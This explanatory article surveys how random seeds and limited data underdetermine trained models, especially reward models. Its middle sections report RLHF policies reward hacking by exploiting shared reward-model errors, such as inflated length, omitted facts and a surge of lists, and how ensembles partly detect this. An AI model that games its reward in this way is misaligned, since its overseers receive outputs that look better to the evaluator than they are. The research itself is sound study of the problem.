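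Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an early language model, 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. For the smaller model, BERT-base, the standard deviation across runs was 0.80 points for test accuracy but only an estimated 0.21 points for true accuracy. The figures for BERT-large were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all the variation came from differences in true accuracy, and two runs could differ by more than 15 points in test accuracy. Training BERT-large several times and keeping the best run is therefore worthwhile, but the BERT-base runs that scored in the top 15% on the validation data were only 0.09 points better than average on the test data.

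In many recent fine-tuning experiments, as with BERT-base, scores vary little between runs. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.13 to 0.8 points over three runs of Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In *PRISM* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning gave an average benchmark score of 82.31%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 over three seeds. The new method's 0.34-point lead on one arithmetic test in a single run was misleading, since it shrank to 0.06 points over three seeds.

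Others look more like BERT-large. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. Three seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a spread larger than the effect of any change they had made to the data or training method. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports an even wider spread for Llama-2 trained on data with 40% of the labels wrong. One seed lost no accuracy, another lost 11%, and a third collapsed. The training method can also affect the spread. In *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026), three seeds of a method that optimises an input image scored between 68.4% and 83.2% on one task, while the scores of two more-conventional methods varied by at most 1.6 points across seeds.

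Independent errors can't explain failures like these, because many answers change together. The low-scoring Greek run left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. In one of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's comparisons, a new seed cut the share of true statements the model recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, as it answered "unknown" more often. Yet all three main runs reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length ranged only from 132 to 152 words. Three runs are too few to say how often such failures happen, but they show that one property of a model can be stable across seeds while another isn't.

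In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) compared individual answers as well as scores. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, with five seeds on 13 tasks. On one version of RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy averaged 69.6% with a standard deviation of 18.2 points, so some runs probably did little better than guessing. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, accuracy averaged 85.05% with a standard deviation of only 0.24 points.

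The BoolQ runs were also very consistent. On average, two runs gave the same answer to 94.8% of the questions, but they were both right on only 82.4% and gave the same wrong answer to 12.3%. About four-fifths of each run's errors were therefore also made by the other run, and the two disagreed far less often (5.2%) than each was wrong (15.0%). The shared errors could come from the shared pre-trained model, the training data or mistaken labels, and training with more seeds would not show which.

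Shared errors also limit how well ensembles work as a safeguard. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, tested a system that sends a case to a human expert when the vote among fine-tuned models is close or their answers are sensitive to small changes in the input. They found that it let far fewer errors through than checking a single model, with only a moderate increase in the experts' workload, but they warn that models can agree and still be wrong.

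### Inputs unlike the training data

The noise explanation also fails when the test images differ in kind from the training images. Jordan tested the 1,000 ImageNet networks on four other collections and estimated how much their true accuracy varied on each:

| Test images | Standard deviation of true accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet's own validation images | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, meant to match ImageNet | 0.071 |
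| ObjectNet, objects in unusual positions and settings | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 0.257 |

On drawings, the standard deviation is more than seven times as large as on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A group of 50 runs can be expected to include two whose true accuracy on drawings differs by more than a point. Networks that did well on drawings also tended to do well on ImageNet-R, which contains many sketch-like images (*R*² = 0.14), but not on ObjectNet (*R*² = 0.001). Some seeds therefore seem to produce networks that are better at classifying drawings in particular, rather than better overall.

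The reason is uncertain. Jordan cites one theory, based on a simple linear model, that the starting weights have more influence on a network's responses to inputs outside the range of the training data. Training on photographs does little to determine how a network responds to features that photographs lack. If the theory is right, the networks' differences on drawings reflect underdetermination rather than noise.

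## Twenty-five reward models that score alike and choose differently

Jordan's ImageNet networks were almost equally accurate on photographs but differed on drawings. D'Amour and colleagues had already made this kind of comparison a general protocol. An engineer trains the same model several times, changing only the seed, checks that ordinary held-out performance barely changes, and then gives every copy the same stress test. Widely varying results suggest underspecification, while equal failure by every copy points to a mismatch between training and use, as with the surgical ink.

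A stress test can compare accuracy across subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. It can change the source or quality of the inputs, for example by adding noise to photographs. It can also alter a single input in a way that should not change the answer. D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in every application they examined, which included image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

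A small spread between seeds doesn't prove that the data allow only one solution. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, consider the largest set of models that all fit the training and validation data but nearly always give different predictions on unfamiliar inputs. They define the degree of underspecification as this set's share of all the models an architecture can represent. Different starting weights don't always lead to significantly different models in the set, so they added a penalty that pushes models to rely on different features. In one of their examples, a question about whether a man in a picture is wearing glasses, three models gave the same answers on most of the training and validation data while relying on different parts of the images, and varying only the seed might have produced just one of these solutions.

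Reward models suit the protocol well because using one changes the inputs it has to score. A reward model learns from a fixed set of human comparisons, but a language model trained to get high scores from it soon writes answers unlike the ones people compared.

### The free constant in a reward model

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*, the probability that a person prefers answer B to answer A is:

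P(B preferred to A) = σ(*r*(*x*, B) − *r*(*x*, A)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. A one-point lead for B gives a 73% probability that a person chooses B, whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101. Adding a constant *C*(*x*) to the score of every answer to a prompt *x* therefore changes none of the predictions, and the constant can differ between prompts. No number of comparisons can determine it, but this underdetermination is harmless to anyone who uses one model to compare answers to the same prompt.

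It stops being harmless when someone combines several models. Suppose a cautious engineer gives each answer the lower of two models' scores:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | −1 | A |
| Model 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | B |
| Lower of the two | −0.5 | −1 | A |
| Model 1 with 10 added | 11 | 9 | A |
| Lower of the two after the addition | −0.5 | 0.5 | B |

Adding 10 to both of model 1's scores does not change its preference for A, but it switches the combined choice to B. The average of the two models would favour A by half a point in both cases, because a constant added to all of a model's scores for one prompt cancels when the answers are compared. Such constants do not always cancel under the minimum or the median.

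*Helping or Herding?* removes this freedom by adding a small penalty to the training objective, proportional to the square of the two scores' sum. For scores of 7 and 6, the penalty is smallest when the constant added to both is −6.5, which makes them 0.5 and −0.5. Reward models that learn from labels on single answers, such as "factual" or "not factual", don't have a free constant, so they don't need the penalty.

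### Five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds

The researchers trained T5, a Google language model, from scratch with five seeds at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. For each task, they then fine-tuned each pretrained model as a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which produced 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were to judge summaries of Reddit posts, the helpfulness of an assistant's replies, and whether news summaries were faithful to the article.

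The pretraining seed controlled the starting weights and the data order. Pretraining ended before the models had seen the whole collection of web text once, so models with different seeds also saw different samples of that same collection.

On held-out data, the 25 models in each group were nearly equal. The standard deviation of accuracy ranged from 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points, and only one of the nine groups exceeded 0.9. The researchers then used the models for best-of-*n* selection, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. For two of the tasks, they recorded how often two reward models picked the same answer out of 16:

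| Task and model size | Held-out accuracy (%) | Same pick, shared pretraining seed (%) | Same pick, different pretraining seeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220M | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 69.5 | 44.7 |
| Summaries, 770M | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 65.1 | 39.4 |
| Summaries, 3B | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 56.7 | 40.0 |
| Helpfulness, 220M | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 62.0 | 40.6 |
| Helpfulness, 770M | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 57.9 | 41.3 |
| Helpfulness, 3B | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 54.7 | 43.6 |

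Models from different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time in every row. They still agreed far more often than two models choosing at random, which would agree on about 6% of prompts. Agreement also depends on the number of candidates. Models from different pretraining seeds agreed on 78–81% of prompts when choosing between two answers, and on 26–30% when choosing among 64 summaries. A larger set is more likely to contain several good answers with nearly equal scores, and it hardly matters which of those a model picks.

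To see whether the differences mattered, the researchers had the other reward models score each model's picks. At the 770M size, a randomly sampled summary scored 0.79 on average. The best of 64 scored 2.91 under the model that picked it, 2.74 under models with the same pretraining seed, and 2.35 under models with different pretraining seeds. The improvement over a random summary was therefore about three-quarters as large under models with different pretraining seeds as under the model that made the pick.

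Some overstatement is unavoidable, because the highest-scoring of 64 answers tends to be one that the reward model overrates, even if its errors are pure noise. But much of the overrating carries over to models with the same pretraining seed. Their scores fell short of the selecting model's by 0.16 points, compared with 0.56 for models from other pretraining seeds. An engineer who checked a reward model only against others fine-tuned from the same pretrained model would therefore miss most of the overrating. Using larger models did not remove it. The gain measured by models from different pretraining seeds was 80% of the selecting model's at 220M parameters and 76% at 3B.

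The models diverged further under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method repeatedly adjusts a language model, called the policy, to increase its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point:

average reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when two models give every output the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart. A small λ lets the policy move further. At intervals during training on the summary task, the researchers sampled five summaries per prompt and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell as training went on, especially with a small λ, and was substantially lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds. An optimised policy may write five very similar summaries, which are harder to rank consistently, and this could explain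 part of the fall.

The researchers conclude that human preference data underspecify a reward model's behaviour on the answers it scores in use. The results fit D'Amour and colleagues' protocol well, because ordinary accuracy is nearly constant and the spread elsewhere is wide. But the experiment didn't vary the number of human comparisons, so it can't show how much of the spread, if any, is noise that more comparisons would reduce.

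### Why the pretraining seed matters more

Reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model start with identical weights, except in any newly added parts, so they inherit the same internal representations of the text. Fine-tuning is also short compared with pretraining, and Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks are much less sensitive to small changes than networks trained from scratch. By contrast, two separately pretrained models may represent the same answer differently before either is trained on human preferences, and that training leaves many of those differences in place.

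*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how such differences develop during pretraining. The researchers used five seeds of the PolyPythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and calculated the average KL divergence between two seeds' predictions of the next token (a word or part of a word).

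For about the first 16 training steps, every model gives all tokens nearly equal probability, so their predictions barely differ between seeds. By step 256 the models have learned how common each token is, and their predictions become more alike. The predictions then diverge sharply until about step 2,000, as the models begin to use the preceding text. After that they slowly converge again, faster in larger models. The smallest models end training about as far apart as they began.

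The models' prediction error falls throughout, even while models trained from different seeds are diverging. Each model gets closer to the real distribution of text in a different way, so two runs can both improve on the shared objective without becoming more alike.

The remaining differences between seeds are small for frequent tokens and for function words such as "the" and "of". They are larger for content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives), and on rare tokens the models differ more at the end of training than at the start. A reward model has to judge what an answer says, which depends heavily on content words. This may explain why separately pretrained reward models disagree so much, but that is an inference, because Fehlauer and colleagues did not test reward models.

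Their results give only weak evidence that the pretraining seed matters less in larger reward models. In the best-of-16 experiment, the gap in agreement between models with shared and different pretraining seeds narrowed at 3 billion parameters, from 25 to 17 points for summaries and from 21 to 11 for helpfulness. But it narrowed mainly because models with a shared pretraining seed agreed less often. Agreement across pretraining seeds rose by only three points for helpfulness and fell by nearly five for summaries.

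### What ensembles repair

If reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. The researchers built ensembles of five models that differed either in the pretraining seed or only in the fine-tuning seed. A larger T5 reward model compared the selected answers with ordinary ones from the starting policy. For the best of 64 summaries at the 3B size, answers chosen by single reward models won 85.3% of these comparisons, those chosen by fine-tuning ensembles won 87.3%, and those chosen by pretraining ensembles won 90.0%. For the best of 32 assistant replies, the figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%.

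The larger model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller models, so it might share their errors. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison at the 3B size with PaLM 2, a Google language model that was not trained on those data. PaLM 2 also rated single reward models significantly below ensembles on both tasks. In best-of-*n* selection, pretraining ensembles were significantly better than fine-tuning ensembles for summaries but not for helpfulness.

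Ensembles made more difference under RLHF, which can push a policy much further from its starting point. The next table gives the larger reward model's average score for summaries after training with two penalties, using the average score of each ensemble:

| Source of reward | 770M, λ = 0.03 | 770M, λ = 0.01 | 220M, λ = 0.03 | 220M, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.51 | 1.43 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
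| Ensemble of fine-tuning seeds | 1.66 | 1.56 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| Ensemble of pretraining seeds | 1.85 | 2.04 | −0.34 | −0.82 |

With a single 770M reward model, weakening the penalty lowered the scores that the larger model gave the summaries, even though the policy was free to earn more reward from the model that trained it. This is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors. An ensemble of models with different fine-tuning seeds didn't prevent the decline, but with an ensemble of models with different pretraining seeds, the summaries kept improving. At 220M parameters, even the pretraining ensemble only reduced the decline. Evaluating with PaLM 2 revealed more reward hacking than evaluating with the larger T5 model, which suggests that the T5 evaluator shared some of the reward models' errors.

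Coste and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about ensembles in 2023, using synthetic preference labels instead of human ones. Pretraining ensembles take much more compute, because they require pretraining a language model several times.

### Errors that every member shares

Averaging can't remove an error that all the models make. Policies acquired five habits during RLHF, whether the reward came from a single model or an ensemble. On the summary task, the summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries in the training data, and optimisation greatly amplified that preference. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the summaries became short and left out numbers, since a summary with little information contains few mistakes. Ensembles helped only slightly on that task, and which kind of seed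 varied made little difference.

About 8% of the replies in the preference data were lists, with no detectable difference in that share between the replies people preferred and those they rejected. After RLHF, the assistant wrote roughly 50% of its replies as lists when trained with any of three of the five reward models in the ensemble, and also when trained with the ensemble itself. Different seeds produced different results, but averaging the reward models did not prevent the increase in lists.

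By D'Amour and colleagues' distinction, the long summaries look more like the surgical ink than like underspecification, because the data contain a real association that every run learns. The preference for lists is harder to explain, because the five pretrained models shared an architecture, a source of web text and a set of human comparisons, and any of these could have caused it. The researchers suggest that ensembles signal uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse answers but too weakly far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

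Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, showed mathematically why disagreement cannot reveal such errors. In a simple version of their model, each judge's score is the answer's true quality plus an error *c* that all the judges share and an error *u* of its own. These errors are independent and average zero. For *J* judges:

- The variance of the error in their average score is Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*J*.
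- The expected variance between their scores is Var(*u*) × (*J* − 1)/*J*.

The formula for disagreement doesn't include the shared error, so a panel that disagrees more can still be more accurate. Five judges with Var(*c*) = 1 and Var(*u*) = 0.5 have a disagreement of 0.4, and their average has an error variance of 1.1. Five other judges with no shared error and Var(*u*) = 3 disagree six times as much, at 2.4, but their average has an error variance of only 0.6.

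More scores from the judges would not help. If every judge overrates lists by two points, the scores are the same as if lists really were two points better. Afrin and Shihab proved that the judges' scores alone are not enough to identify shared errors that vary from answer to answer, so finding them requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

Afrin and Shihab also estimated how much independent information a real panel provides. If the errors of *J* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is equivalent to *J*/(1 + (*J* − 1)ρ) independent judges. Four reward models from three model families were equivalent to only about 1.5, which implies a correlation a little above 0.5. This estimate is probably too low, because they measured errors against another reward model, and they proved that independent mistakes in that reference model look exactly like errors shared by all the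 judges.

A further experiment used school mathematics problems, whose answers could be checked exactly. Averaging the scores of five judges selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). More elaborate ways of combining the scores were not reliably better at picking correct answers than a plain average. The language model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

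### Disagreement as a warning sign

Engineers can also use disagreement to decide when not to trust a reward. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models based on Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, with the same data, settings and number of epochs. The ten models gave widely different scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman. The researchers attribute such differences partly to limited preference data and partly to the randomness of training for only a few epochs.

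The Superman example is weak evidence by itself because it compares absolute scores. Unless training fixes the free constant, ten Bradley-Terry models can give an answer very different scores and still rank all the answers to that prompt identically. Comparing the models on the difference between two answers' scores would avoid this problem.

If the differences remain, their meaning depends on how the models were trained. Suppose ten reward models share one frozen language model and differ only in a final linear layer, often called a head. With a small penalty on large weights, the objective is convex and has a single best solution, so heads trained to completion on the same data would agree. Any disagreement would then come from stopping early and would not show how well the preference data determine the answer. If fine-tuning also changes the language model's weights, several solutions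 may fit equally well, and disagreement can survive long training. Training all ten models for longer on the same data would help to tell these cases apart.

Disagreement may be useful even if its cause is unknown. Banerjee and colleagues changed RLHF so that the penalty for moving away from the starting model grows with the variance between reward models. They trained 80 policies with this method and 80 with the usual one, using GPT-2 as the starting model and a larger reward model as the standard of true quality. With their method, 5% of policies ended up worse than the starting model, compared with 29% with the usual one, and average reward did not differ significantly. However, their theory treats each score as the true reward plus independent noise that averages zero, so it excludes errors that all the models share.

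Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) tested directly whether disagreement predicts mistakes in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* They fine-tuned five preference models from one 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, varying both the seed and the set of about 10,000 training comparisons. A larger language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, supplied the correct answers in place of people. On 37,614 held-out comparisons, the variance between the five predicted probabilities averaged 0.0100 where the ensemble was wrong and 0.0057 where it was right. These are typical spreads of about 10 and 7.5 percentage points.

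Accuracy fell from 92.0% in the tenth of comparisons with the least disagreement to 59.4% in the tenth with the most. Disagreement therefore helps identify errors, but checking the most disputed tenth of comparisons would find only about 17% of the ensemble's errors. A randomly chosen error has higher variance than a randomly chosen correct prediction 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Averaging the models also improved accuracy only slightly, from 74.1–75.2% for individual models to 75.7% for the ensemble.

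Formenti and colleagues got slightly better results with a simpler signal, ranking comparisons by how close the ensemble's average probability was to 50%. This put the error first 71% of the time. Part of the variance may just reflect close calls, because the Bradley-Terry curve σ is steepest near 50%. Score differences of −0.2 and 0.2 from two models give probabilities of 45% and 55%, while differences of 2.8 and 3.2, which are equally far apart, give 94% and 96%.

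Formenti and colleagues then trained two language models to produce pairs of answers on which the ensemble would disagree. One wrote an answer meant to keep disagreement low, and the other wrote an alternative meant to raise it. Average variance nearly tripled, from 0.0051 to 0.0139, and the share of pairs that were both highly disputed and wrongly judged rose from 4.4% to 9.6%. But the ensemble's overall error rate fell from 34.3% on pairs from the untrained models to 19.4% on the new pairs. More disagreement can therefore point to more errors within one set of answers, but a set with more disagreement than another can still have fewer errors.

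It is less clear whether training on disputed cases improves a model. In a pilot, Afrin and Shihab trained a small Qwen model either on prompts where several judges disagreed strongly or on the same number of random prompts. Over three seeds, a separate judge scored the models trained on disputed prompts higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The average difference was 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069, so the pilot does not show a reliable benefit or establish that the two methods are equivalent. With only three pairs of runs, the exact test they used could not have given a two-sided p-value below 0.25, even when all three pairs favored the same method.

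In 2022, Gleave and Irving had also found that choosing training examples by disagreement between reward models was no better than choosing at random. According to Afrin and Shihab, Gleave and Irving thought this was partly because models fine-tuned from a single language model are similar. A further limitation of the 2026 pilot was that the preference labels for both groups of prompts came from the judges' average score, so any error that all the judges shared would have passed into the training data whichever prompts the researchers chose.

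## Reward models trained on people who disagree: runs can agree where no answer exists

Afrin and Shihab's analysis assumes that every answer has a true quality, which judges estimate with some error. But on many prompts, people disagree about which answer is better without anyone being mistaken. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had compared each pair of answers. Not counting cases with only slight preferences, annotators disagreed about the better answer in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In the samples the researchers read closely, answer length played a part in 38% and 44% of these disagreements, respectively, and errors in the answers in only 14% and 24%.

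Reward models trained from different seeds can agree about pairs that people disagree about, because a reward model learns to summarise votes, and a set of votes can have one best summary even when the question people voted on has no single answer.

### Split votes and cycles

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of *d* in A's favour predicts that a share σ(*d*) of choices will go to A, so the average loss is:

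*L*(*d*) = −0.6 ln σ(*d*) − 0.4 ln σ(−*d*)

This curve is convex, and its only minimum is at σ(*d*) = 0.6, so *d* = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. With enough votes and a flexible enough network, every well-trained run ends up there, whatever its seed.

A gap of 0.41 describes a mild preference for A, but it may be that no one has that preference. Perhaps 60% of people strongly want the short answer, A, and 40% strongly want the long one. The gap would be the same if everyone slightly preferred A and chose it six times out of ten. Single anonymous votes can't distinguish these two cases, but asking the same people again would.

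With three answers, the votes may not fit any ranking. Suppose three equally large groups of annotators rank answers A, B and C as follows:

| Pair | Group 1: A, B, C | Group 2: B, C, A | Group 3: C, A, B | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | 2 to 1 for A |
| B or C | B | B | C | 2 to 1 for B |
| C or A | A | C | C | 2 to 1 for C |

Taken alone, each vote calls for a gap of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 in the winner's favour. But the gaps are differences between three scores, so they must add up to zero around the cycle:

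(*r*A − *r*B) + (*r*B − *r*C) + (*r*C − *r*A) = 0

Three gaps of 0.69 add up to 2.08, but the gaps must add up to zero. Because the loss curve is convex and the same for each pair, the total loss is lowest when the gaps are equal, so each gap must be zero. All runs therefore converge to a three-way tie, although every annotator has a clear ranking.

The tie can be detected in the loss. A reward model that scores the answers equally predicts a 50% chance for every pair, which gives an average loss of ln 2 = 0.693 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). A model that could set a separate probability for each pair would predict two-thirds for each winner and reach 0.637. More data or longer training will not remove the excess loss of 0.057 nats. An engineer can look for this excess by training a second model that takes both answers as input and outputs a probability directly, then comparing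 the two models on held-out votes. If the second model has learned the cycle, about 130 votes on these pairs would be enough for the expected difference to reach two standard errors.

Excess loss shows only that no set of scores fits the vote shares. With the 60–40 split, the Bradley-Terry model reaches 0.673 nats, the lowest loss possible for any model, so there is no excess even though people are divided. Excess loss can also appear when a ranking agrees with every majority. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with 75% of the votes, the ranking A, B, C does so, but scores that fit the first two votes would predict 90% for A over C. An engineer who finds excess loss therefore has to check whether the majorities form a cycle.

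### Forced choices near a tie

Runs do disagree when they must choose between options with close scores. Suppose training noise gives each run's score gap a standard deviation of 0.1. With 60% of the votes for A, the true gap is 0.4, or four standard deviations above zero, so nearly every run picks A. With 51%, the gap is 0.04. About 34% of runs then pick B, and two runs make different choices 45% of the time.

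More votes would shrink the noise until all the runs ranked A first. In the three-way tie, more votes would bring the scores closer together without settling the choice, as with the k-means groups at 0, 5 and 10. If the noise affects all three scores equally, two runs will rank different answers first two-thirds of the time. But answers can also tie because everyone thinks they are equally good, so disagreement between runs does not show whether people are divided or indifferent.

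Real reward models may not come close to a tie even when people are evenly split, because they are trained on only a few votes per pair and have to generalise from other pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on majority ratings from 1 to 5. The average gap between its scores for two answers was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better one, 1.34 when they strongly disagreed, and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. In conventional reward models, a contested pair had a smaller gap than one on which people agreed only 40–49% of the time, slightly less than the 50% expected by chance. Training on every vote instead of the majority's did not help. Noise is less likely to reverse a large gap, so such models' verdicts on contested questions are probably quite repeatable.

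### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) develops the general theory behind these examples. In the paper, "hidden context" means anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. The paper shows that with a small penalty on large scores, the training objective has a unique minimum, and it proves that the scores at this minimum rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average share of the vote against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited votes, with every pair compared equally often.

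Borda count can differ from majority rule. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives B the highest score, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. If the comparisons had not included C, an unpopular third answer, A would have scored highest. All seeds agree in both cases, even though the winner depends on whether C is in the data.

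Votes also don't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants and can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about it, while the 20% with low incomes gain 10. Mentioning the grant brings an average benefit of 1.2, but users vote 4 to 1 against it. If low-income users gained only 2 units, the average would be −0.4, but the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank answers by average benefit, even with unlimited data. So we can't tell from the runs' agreement on a reward which answer does more good.

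The researchers also tested the theory on a public data set in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained a reward model on both halves without indicating which standard applied to each comparison, then had it score pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The model blended the two standards, although no annotator had been asked to apply them together. It scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of the prompts, compared with 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness half and 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness half.

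### Representing the split directly

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy was a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean and a variance. The means accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on each standard separately, but only 53% when it was trained on both, so the model detected the conflict without being given information about it. Another version predicts a probability for each of several score levels. When the researchers used it to judge answers by the bottom 1% of their predicted range, the share of harmful choices fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, two points below the ordinary combined model.

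*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses several reward models instead. It calls an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for each pair of answers, the share of models that favour one answer over the other matches the share of people who do. In the cyclic example, three equally weighted models, one for each group's ranking, would reproduce every 2-to-1 vote exactly. The paper proves that the number of models needed for an average squared error of ε grows no faster than 1/ε, however many annotators there are.

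These ensembles differ from a set of models trained with different seeds because the training method makes their members disagree. It fits each new model to the part of the vote shares that the earlier models missed. On four data sets, two to four models matched the votes better than any single model that always picks a winner. Such a single model is easy to beat because it can't output a vote share like 60%, which an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can. The ensemble's advantage is that each member has its own ranking, which developers can use to train a separate language model for that point of view.

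The members do not necessarily correspond to real groups of people. Suppose annotators split 50–50 on every pair among A, B and C. Half may rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so nobody puts B first. The same splits would also arise if half ranked them B, C, A and the other half A, C, B, but then half the annotators would put B first. Halpern and colleagues therefore try only to match the votes, not to recover the groups.

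Models that predict a variance have a similar problem, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. If answer *i* has a mean score *rᵢ* and a standard deviation *sᵢ*, and people's scores follow a bell curve, the model predicts:

P(answer 1 preferred) = Φ((*r*₁ − *r*₂) / √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²))

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by ten changes none of the predictions. Two runs could therefore fit the votes equally well with variances that differ by a factor of 100, and even knowing the votes exactly would not determine the variance.

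Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two anchors, labels that record whether an answer's quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. The shares of people who rate the answer above each threshold determine the mean and standard deviation of its quality. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of people rate an answer above 0 and 50% rate it above 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 1. If the first share is 69% instead, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

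On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, small Llama models trained on MultiPref votes scored 71.7% with the Bradley-Terry method, 73.2% with a predicted variance but no anchors, and 78.4–82.1% with anchors. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the Bradley-Terry model scored 59.3%, higher than two of the anchored versions (56.3% and 58.2%). The anchor labels came from another reward model or a large language model, so part of the improvement may come from what those models had already learned, and the predicted variance may not be on the scale of people's own ratings.

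### Whether variance between runs tracks disagreement between people

In theory, disagreement between people and disagreement between runs should be largely separate. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for measuring uncertainty in reward models, states the usual assumption that the reward is a fixed function and that split votes come from randomness in the choices. Under this assumption, a 60–40 split affects the probability that each run predicts, while the spread between runs reflects only what training has not determined. Banerjee and colleagues also treated them separately, using the variance between ten reward models in one experiment and asking language models in another to estimate how widely a diverse population's scores would vary.

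The closest direct measurement comes from image classifiers. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, fine-tuned eight networks of three types and compared their answers with the votes of about 50 people on each CIFAR-10 test image. All eight networks agreed on 93% of the images where people were unanimous, but also on 78% of those where people disagreed. The 78% figure overstates the mismatch, because a single stray vote was enough to count an image as divided. Rank correlation, which accounts for the size of the split, was still only 0.315. It was 0.421 on photographs of facial expressions, each labelled by about ten people.

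The networks' average uncertainty about their own answers correlated more strongly with human disagreement, at 0.363 and 0.572. This fits the theory, since a split among people should show up more in each model's probabilities than in differences between models. Singh and Pakrashi suggest that the networks were so often unanimous because they were trained on one label per image, which left out any disagreement among people.

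Evidence from text suggests a closer link. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that 13 language models disagreed with each other much more on texts that also divided human coders. In the studies with more reliable coding, the models' average agreement with an additional human coder was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. But these were 13 different models, just as Singh and Pakrashi used eight different networks. Differences in design or training data may expose ambiguity that changing only the seed would not.

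*Distributed NLI* (Zhou, Nie and Bansal, 2021) tested how well models predict how people's opinions divide on whether one sentence follows from another. Random seeds were one of its sources of variation. Ensembles of separately trained networks came closer to the human split than a single network's probabilities, but still scored far below the estimated human limit. Averaging can improve probabilities by removing noise, so the improvement does not show that the networks disagreed where people did.

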